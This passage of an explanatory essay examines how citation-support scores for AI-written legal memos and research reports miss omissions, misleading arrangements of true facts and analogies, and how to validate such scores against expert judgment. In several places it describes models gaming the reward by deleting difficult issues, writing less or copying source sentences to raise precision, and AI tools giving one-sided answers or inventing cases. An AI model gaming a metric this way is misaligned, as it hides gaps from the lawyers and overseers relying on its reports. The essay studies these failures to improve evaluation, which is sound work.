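A brief that omits an adverse case can still have a perfect citation score, and disclosing the case can lower that score. Suppose a brief states that a landlord must give thirty days' notice, cites Case A, and adds "but see Case E", the usual signal for a case that points the other way. Case A supports the claim on its own and Case E doesn't support it, so ALCE's rule marks Case E as irrelevant and the claim's precision falls from 1 to 0.5. If the judge scoring the citations reads the two cases together, it might even decide that the claim has no support.

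The writer can avoid the penalty by adding a separate sentence about what the court held in Case E. The evaluator can also exempt contrary citations. Verma did this by testing only citations offered as direct support, which excluded those giving background, comparisons or contrary authority. The excluded citations made up 20% of the case citations in the court opinions and 27% in the briefs. Counting them all as failed support would penalise normal legal writing.

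A memo can also leave out part of a legal test. To win a negligence claim, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. A memo could establish the duty, the breach and the harm with flawless citations but never discuss causation, and the client might then lose on that point.

Researchers leave out inconvenient evidence too. Greenberg examined the belief that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements. Ten papers contained original data. The four that supported the claim received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. On average, each supportive paper was cited more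 than 20 times as often as each of the other six.

The six neglected papers were not obviously minor. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28, and five or fewer in each of the other seven. A later article that cited only the four supportive papers could describe each of them correctly and pass every support check.

This is an extreme case, but other fields show similar patterns. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that, among human studies of the chemical bisphenol A, papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network of 72 studies, including 51 follow-up studies of surgery for colorectal cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the operation works received only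 two citations in the network.

AI research tools also often present only one side. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested deep research agents on debate questions and found that 55% to 95% of their answers were one-sided. Citation accuracy was a poor guide to balance. The agent with the highest share of one-sided answers (94.8%) had the third-best citation accuracy of the six listed (62.1%). When the evaluators framed the same debate first in favour and then against, GPT-5's deep research tool gave a one-sided answer each time.

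*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* cites two earlier studies in which AI search answers also followed the slant of the user's question. A lawyer who asks for cases that support a client may therefore get a well-cited draft that omits the case that defeats their argument. But one-sidedness is only a rough sign of omission. Sometimes nearly all the good evidence is on one side, and an answer that presents both sides can still miss the most important study.

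### True statements that give a false account

A writer can mislead by the way they arrange supported claims, even if nothing is missing. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests for this with MontageLie, a set of deceptive texts made entirely of true statements. Changing the order of events can make an effect look like a cause. A checker that splits the text into single claims finds support for each one but ignores their order, so it misses the false impression.

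A legal brief can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a tenant's lawyer writes, "The tenant complained about the heating on 3 March. On 10 March the landlord told her to leave." The evidence confirms both dates, and most readers will infer that the landlord retaliated. The passage misleads them if the landlord had already decided in February to sell the building.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) uses a similar example, in which a couple fights and breaks up, but one partner had decided to leave before the fight. It argues that fact-checkers should consider what readers will naturally infer as well as what strictly follows from the words. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls this kind of deception "pragmatic distortion" and distinguishes it from fabrication and omission.

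Lawyers also mislead with real quotations. Colorado Bar Association (2018) gives the examples of replacing a quotation's key words with an ellipsis and quoting a dissent without saying so. A dissent is the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the court's decision, but it often appears in the same document as that decision, so a simple search would find the quoted words there.

Many research papers can together create a misleading picture even when most of them cite their sources accurately. Greenberg found that much of the support for the amyloid claim came from papers with no data on it. A review stated the claim, later papers cited the review, and others cited those papers. Greenberg calls this amplification and measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations between papers. By 2007 the network contained 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 critical of it.

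Those paths led back to very little evidence. One review appeared on 63% of them, and four reviews by the same research group appeared on 95%. The four supportive data papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. An AI research report could cite dozens of these papers correctly and still give the impression that many independent sources agree.

A support check would have caught some of the problems. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it found no amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Other papers stated as fact that amyloid builds up before other signs of the disease, but cited papers that only suggested it. Of the 37 citations for that point, nine were to papers that contained nothing about the timing.

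But later papers that accurately repeated these mistakes would pass a check of each citation. Over ten years, the three misleading citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths. To see how much selective citation mattered, Greenberg built a simulated network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities. The amyloid claim may still be true, but the published citations hid a real dispute, which nobody could have discovered by checking only whether each source supported its claim.

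### Arguments that no source contains

The most valuable sentence in a memo may be one that no source states. Suppose the court in Case A ruled that home tenants must get thirty days' notice so that they have time to find another home. A lawyer for a shop tenant might write, "A shop tenant also needs time to find new premises, so a court could extend the rule to shops." The lawyer needs the comparison with Case A because no court has yet ruled on shop tenants, so there is no decision to cite for that conclusion.

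Legal arguments often use analogy in this way, as Verma points out, but a support judge usually checks whether the claim follows from the source. Since the opinion in Case A doesn't mention shops, a strict judge will reject the lawyer's sentence. It will also reject "Case A requires thirty days' notice for shop tenants". Both sentences get the same score, although the first is an honest argument and the second misstates the law.

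Verma's prompt pushes the judge further in this direction by telling it that indirect references generally suggest a citation is not on point. That instruction is reasonable in a test of direct support, but in a training reward it could discourage a model from arguing by analogy at all.

Deleting the analogies raises the score, as deleting other unsupported claims does, but without them the document is a list of rules that doesn't answer the client's question. Rewarding models for supported claims can already make them write less, so an evaluator should be especially careful about penalising the analogies.

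Exempting analysis from the score avoids that penalty, but a bad analogy then counts the same as a good one.

The same difficulty affects original research. One paper may report that a drug lowers the level of a protein, and another that people with a disease have too much of that protein. A report that proposes testing the drug on those patients goes beyond both papers. A statement can count as supported if it follows from a source by simple inference, but neither paper implies that the drug will help. On unsolved questions like those in *OpenBioRQ*, a report that contains only directly supported statements can summarise what researchers know but can't suggest an answer.

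### Which gaps a program could check

Developers could catch more of these errors by adding checks, which work best for the status of a source. A program can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, which court decided a case, and whether a higher court reversed it. To catch the *Reynolds* error, the program would also have to trace the rule back to *Casey*. A model with access to a citator could plausibly do that, because opinions normally name the cases their rules come from.

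Deciding which authority controls is harder. When a lawyer asked whether the duty of disclosure extends to rulings by lower courts and courts of the same rank, the North Carolina State Bar replied that the duty covers authority that controls the court hearing the case. The lawyer must determine, as a matter of law, which authority that is. A table of courts would settle many of these questions, but it can't separate a holding from a passing remark. Magesh and colleagues wrote that the models of the time couldn't do this either, though newer models may be better at it.

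An evaluator can check for omissions when someone can list what the answer should contain. *DECOR* (2026), a method for detecting deception by language models, starts from a known set of facts and weights each by its importance. It then checks how the model's response deals with each fact. In one example, the facts included a college's lack of elite partnerships. The response left this out and said the college was "actively expanding", so *DECOR* marked the omission. An evaluator could check a legal claim the same way when its elements appear in a statute.

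Open research questions don't come with such a list. As a partial substitute, Chen and colleagues used the authorities a court had cited. In one task, they gave models some of a court's citations and asked for the rest, and no model working from memory scored above 6.35 out of 100. The court's list is useful because the judges did rely on those cases, but Chen and colleagues don't present it as a complete list of relevant law. A court may have overlooked a case that neither side mentioned.

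Greenberg's method gives a fuller list for a single scientific claim. Greenberg searched 766 papers, classified every relevant citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and had a second investigator check 17% of the papers. AI agents could probably do much of this work now, and an evaluator could then see which data papers a report had ignored. But a research report may make a hundred claims, so this seems practical only for the few that its conclusion depends on.

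Tools can also check some arguments, especially those that rest on arithmetic, dates or the order of events. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed data and uses a logic program to test them. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. A similar tool could work out whether a lawsuit missed its deadline. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* proposes DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as the individual facts. DoveScore should help with the landlord's notice if the February decision is in the evidence, but not with a passage that misleads by emphasis.

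Formal logic doesn't solve the problem of implied meaning, because a statement can follow validly from true premises and still mislead. It also can't settle an analogy. A program could confirm that the court in Case A gave the reason the lawyer describes, and that the client rents a shop. But competent lawyers may disagree about whether shop tenants are similar enough to home tenants for the rule to cover them, and a court would have to decide.

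## Testing the score against expert judgment and adding what it lacks

A citation score that overlooks serious faults can still be a useful proxy if documents with good citations tend to be good in other ways. Some studies find that systems with better citations also write better reports, while others find that they write worse ones. Citation scores are a weaker guide to which of two answers to the same question an expert would prefer than to which system writes better reports.

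### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to four AI search engines. Crowdworkers rated how helpful each answer seemed on a five-point scale, then checked its citations.

| Engine | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
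| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Precision and perceived utility had a correlation of −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Liu, Zhang and Liang think copying explains this. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution that the cited pages supported but that didn't answer the question. Engines whose wording stayed closer to their sources also had higher precision. Pham and colleagues later produced the same behaviour on purpose by rewarding support.

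The −0.96 correlation comes from only four averages, which differ by at most 0.28 points in utility. Recall doesn't show the same pattern. Without YouChat, which cited very little, the engines with higher recall also had higher utility. The raters were not experts, and they judged helpfulness before they opened the sources. The audit shows that people could find an answer helpful without good citations, but not that good citations make answers worse.

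### Readers who count citations and readers who check them

Later studies suggest that the relationship depends on who is reading. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes by members of the public on pairs of AI search answers. Voters favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). *OmniScientist* (2025) found that when one literature review had many more citations than the other, the number of citations almost decided the vote.

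Researchers seem harder to impress with citations than the public. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers comparing answers to scientific questions preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length and content. When an answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the diversity of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. Both effects are small, but the first is the opposite of the public's preference for more citations.

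Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. All four favoured diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did, and one of them, Skywork, penalised additional citations far more heavily. Two others strongly preferred longer answers. An evaluator who validates a citation score against public votes or a model's overall preference therefore can't assume that experts would agree.

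### Expert rankings of research reports

Hwang and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their experts ranked reports from six systems on 200 computer science questions, which gave 600 pairs of reports, each judged by two experts. The table shows how often each automatic score matched an expert's preference.

| Score | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 59.0% |
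| Citation recall | 41.9% | 58.4% |
| Coverage of necessary points | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Relevance to the question | 34.5% | 35.2% |
| Average of the four | 51.6% | 62.4% |

Ties counted as a third possible result, so random guessing would match the experts about a third of the time if all three results were equally common. The citation scores matched somewhat more often. The average of all four scores came close to the 55.0% rate at which the experts agreed with each other, which suggests that citations and content each contribute something.

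Hwang and colleagues ran a smaller study with 45 questions chosen to be in or near each expert's field. Citation precision now matched the experts' preferences in about half of the pairs, while coverage and relevance matched in less than a third. But the experts had just checked five to eight claims in every report, which may have made them give citations more weight than usual.

Judge errors explain only part of the mismatch. When the experts and the model checked the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on recall and 75% on precision. The rest of the mismatch probably reflects what experts value besides citations. The experts differed a lot in this respect, and one expert's rankings followed citation recall much more closely than another's.

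Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, had sixteen scientists compare AI answers with answers by human experts. The scientists preferred GPT-4o's answer in only about a third of cases. Without a search tool, GPT-4o invented 78 to 90% of its citations on recent literature, and its answers left out a lot. When GPT-4o worked inside OpenScholar, a system that retrieves scientific papers, the scientists preferred its answers 70% of the time. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the human experts', so the preference must have come mostly from something else, and Asai and colleagues point to coverage and organisation. Very bad citations may be a good warning sign of a bad report, but small differences between good scores are weak evidence of which report is better.

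### Benchmarks that score citations and quality separately

*DeepResearch Bench* combines its citation check with a separate quality score, called RACE. A judge model compares each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and whether it follows the instructions. The evaluators first remove the citation formatting. These are some of the results from 2025:

| System | Quality score | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per task |
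|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

The two rankings disagree. Of the 16 systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations but the lowest quality score. The rank correlation between quality and citation accuracy is −0.29. The correlation between quality and the number of supported citations is 0.64, probably partly because thorough reports contain more of everything. The quality score may also be biased, since Gemini 2.5 Pro both produced the reference reports and served as the judge.

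*CompareDR* found much closer agreement in November 2026. It scored nine newer systems separately on evidence and reasoning, and the two scores ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order. In the most notable exception, ChatGPT Deep Research led on evidence and LongCat-DeepResearch led on reasoning.

One reason for the difference may be that *CompareDR*'s evidence score includes the quality of the sources as well as whether they support the claims. The same model, GPT-5.5, judged both evidence and reasoning, so a good general impression could also have raised both scores. Its judgments on evidence matched human ones in only 58.75% of pairs, the lowest rate among the five qualities tested.

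*CompareDR* also tested whether checking the sources made its overall verdicts more like those of human readers. The evaluator agreed with readers on 69 of 80 pairs both with and without the results of those checks. The checks may still be useful, because a reader can prefer a report without noticing that one of its sources is wrong. Agreement with overall preferences is therefore a poor way to test a citation checker.

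### A trial that measured quality and hallucinations separately

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2025) reports a randomised trial with 127 upper-level law students. The students used 2024 versions of Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Each student completed two assignments with each tool and two without AI. The six assignments included a client email, a legal memo and a motion. The graders didn't know which tool a student had used, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. They scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

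The AI tool that improved quality more also produced more hallucinations. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview raised quality by about 10 to 28% on four of the six assignments, compared with 8 to 15% for Vincent AI. Using o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. But the researchers found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI and 4 without AI.

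Among the tools, o1-preview would have ranked last by hallucinations alone but first by quality grades alone, and the quality grades would have hidden the material it invented. Vals AI avoids the same problem by scoring accuracy and authoritativeness separately.

The hallucination counts are too small to support a firm ranking. If o1-preview and unaided work had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. vLex, the company behind Vincent AI, advertised in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its tool hallucinated even less than humans, but the difference was one hallucination. The students could also correct a tool's output before submitting it, so the counts don't measure how often the tools themselves hallucinate.

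### Why ranking systems well is not enough

A citation score can rank systems correctly even when the highest-scoring draft isn't the best one. Suppose systems X, Y and Z each write three drafts of the same memo, and a lawyer who can't see the citation scores grades each of the nine drafts out of 100.

| System | First draft: citation score / grade | Second draft | Third draft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
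| X | 94 / 72 | 90 / 85 | 86 / 83 | 90 / 80 |
| Y | 84 / 66 | 79 / 75 | 77 / 69 | 80 / 70 |
| Z | 73 / 52 | 70 / 60 | 67 / 68 | 70 / 60 |

The citation score and the lawyer's judgment agree perfectly on system averages, but they usually disagree on drafts from the same system. Overall, they favour the same draft in 27 of 36 pairs (75%). This includes 25 of the 27 pairs from different systems but only 2 of the 9 from the same system. Choosing each system's highest-scoring draft would select the memo the lawyer considered its worst every time.

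The citation score could agree with expert judgment when comparing systems but not when comparing drafts from the same system. This could happen if stronger systems are better at both citation and analysis, but each system's highest-scoring draft scores well because it leaves out a difficult issue. A buyer could then still use the score to choose between systems, but a developer who used it to choose drafts, or to reward them in training, would make the memos worse.

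Automated scores can agree with experts more closely across systems than within a question. Across four agents, the quality score in *DeepResearch Bench* correlated with expert scores at more than 0.99. Within single questions, the average correlation was 0.60, even after the evaluators removed 13 of the 50 questions because the experts disagreed too much. Scores from a judge model given a plain instruction also reached nearly 0.99 across the agents, but only 0.40 within questions. With so few agents, almost any reasonable score can correlate highly with expert scores.

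Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.40 across systems and 0.25 across individual reports. These studies compared different systems' answers to the same question. Drafts from a single model are probably closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

### How to validate a citation score

An evaluator can test a score before relying on it, in five steps:

1. Have experts grade a sample of documents blind.
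2. Measure agreement between systems and, separately, between drafts that answer the same question.
3. Plant errors of each kind and see which ones lower the score.
4. Repeat the scoring with a judge from another model family.
5. Repeat the expert comparison after training.

For blind grading, the evaluator should give all documents the same format and hide each one's citation score and which system wrote it. At least two experts should grade the same part of the sample, because how often they agree shows how closely a score could reasonably match expert judgment. It is also safer to collect the experts' overall preferences before anyone checks citations.

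How well the score matches expert judgment also depends on the expert. In Hwang and colleagues' smaller study, the automatic score agreed more often with experts judging questions near their field (65.0%) than with those judging questions they had written themselves (57.3%). A legal evaluator worried about missing authorities needs experts who wrote the questions, even though the score will probably agree with them less often.

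In the second step, the evaluator should compare drafts within each question and then average the results over many questions. If the score is meant for training, the drafts should come from the model the developer plans to train. The evaluator should also check whether the result depends largely on one system. When Hwang and colleagues left out one product, Elicit, the correlation between systems rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

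Planted errors show which faults a score can detect. For a legal memo, the evaluator could make one change at a time:

- invent a case, or change a page number
- overstate what a case decided
- rely on a case that a higher court has overruled
- remove an adverse case, or a whole issue along with its citations
- replace a careful analogy with a weak one.

A citation score should fall after the first two kinds of change, but it may stay the same or rise after the others. The test also needs harmless edits, such as rewording a sentence, to catch a judge that marks down every change. *CompareDR* tested its evaluator on edited reports that human reviewers had confirmed were better or worse than the originals. The evaluator recognised 32 of the 40 improved reports but only 19 of the 40 that had become worse. *CompareDR* also used these reports to tune the threshold for a tie, so the results on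 new reports could be lower.

A second judge shows whether a ranking depends on the model that produced it. In *CompareDR*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked the systems exactly as GPT-5.5 did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 with theirs. An evaluator who had tried only DeepSeek as the second judge would have concluded that the choice of judge didn't matter. Judges can also agree and be wrong, for example when both overlook a missing statute.

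The last step is necessary because training can break the citation score's earlier agreement with expert judgment. Experts should compare answers to the same new questions from before and after training, without knowing which is which. If the citation score has risen but the experts don't prefer the new answers, the developer should stop optimising the score. Pham and colleagues' whole-answer comparisons suggest that having fewer unsupported sentences doesn't necessarily make an answer much better overall.

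The comparison also needs enough pairs. If experts prefer the trained model's answer in 60% of pairs, a standard test needs about 195 pairs, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At Hwang and colleagues' pace of about a quarter of an hour per report, judging both reports in each pair would take nearly 100 hours. That would cost about $3,000 at the $31 an hour they paid, or nearly $20,000 at the roughly $200 an hour implied by Yang and colleagues' attorney costs.

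### What to add and what it costs

The results show which supplements a score needs. The table gives rough costs for legal work, using attorney time at $200 an hour.

| Supplement | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of required issues and adverse authorities | Omissions | About $800 per question, reusable for every draft |
| Citator check | Overruled or reversed authorities | Up to $100 per database query |
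| Expert comparison of two memos | Quality of the argument | About $100 per pair |
| Length and copying monitors | Signs of padding, deletion and copying | Almost nothing |

The $800 figure is based on the four attorney-hours that Drozdov and colleagues needed to build each question. That is expensive for a single memo, unless a developer spreads the cost over thousands of drafts scored on the same question. A useful item would be "discusses Case E or explains why it doesn't apply", because requiring only a citation would reward a model for adding the name without dealing with the problem. Someone also has to update the list when the law changes.

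Checklists for research reports can be long. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark described in StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), has 20 to 43 expert-written criteria for each task. *CompareDR* reduced the work of writing criteria by having models draft them from existing benchmarks and people select and revise the drafts. This method probably works less well for listing adverse authorities, because a reviewer can easily approve a list without noticing that a case is missing.

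Expert instructions can also make a model judge more reliable. In *DEER* (2025), five model judges with a plain prompt agreed with human graders on 68% of pairs. Agreement rose to 77% when the prompt listed the qualities to assess, and to 84% when it also included expert guidance. Human graders agreed with each other on 79%. In *LifeSearch* (2026), checklist scores ranked seven recent systems almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But *LifeSearch* reports this agreement only for rankings of systems, so it doesn't show whether the scores could identify the better of two drafts.

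In training, a developer can reduce the cost of citator checks by storing each case's result and checking again only after a set period. For a finished memo, the checks should start with the authorities its conclusion depends on.

Expert comparisons are the only supplement in the table that tests the argument directly. It makes sense to use them where the automatic scores disagree, such as on a memo with excellent citations but low coverage. The evaluator should also include some randomly chosen pairs, since the automatic scores can agree and still be wrong.

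Monitors should track the number of words and claims, and the share of copied source text and refusals. Developers can use sudden changes in these numbers to identify which drafts to read. The numbers work better as warnings than as targets, because the right length depends on the question and judges can be biased towards longer or shorter answers. Two of Hou and colleagues' judges favoured long answers, while *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) suggests that its judge may have penalised Gemini's reports for being much longer than the others.

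### A floor or a score to maximise

An evaluator can set a minimum citation score and choose the highest-quality document that meets it, rather than the document with the highest citation score. On *DeepResearch Bench*, choosing by citation accuracy alone would select Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest quality score. Requiring at least 80% citation accuracy and then choosing by quality would select Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research.

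The main argument for a floor is that once a draft passes, a model gains nothing by deleting a difficult issue or copying another sentence. A floor also fits the trial's results for o1-preview, because a lawyer could remove the invented material and keep the better analysis.

But a floor treats documents just above and just below it very differently. OpenAI Deep Research, which had the second-highest quality score, would pass a 75% floor but fail an 80% one. The checker also makes errors. At the false alarm rate Verma measured for GPT-5.4, even a floor that allowed two flags would reject about one in five memos with 12 good citations, so someone has to read the flagged citations before rejecting a memo.

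Maximising the score makes more sense than setting a floor when citations are still poor. Under a 90% floor, a model that improves from 40% to 60% gets no credit. A floor also doesn't reward fixing the remaining errors once the model passes. A brief with 40 citations and a score of 95% still has two bad ones, and either could embarrass the lawyer who files it.

Whichever approach an evaluator chooses for support, an invented source should still fail a finished document until someone removes or replaces it. In training, a developer could combine the two approaches by capping the citation term, for example

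reward = quality + w × min(citation score, 0.9),

where w is the weight on citations. Unlike the gated rewards that some developers use, this gives credit for every improvement up to 0.9 and none beyond it. It doesn't stop a model from deleting claims to reach the cap, so the quality term still has to include the issues that those claims address.
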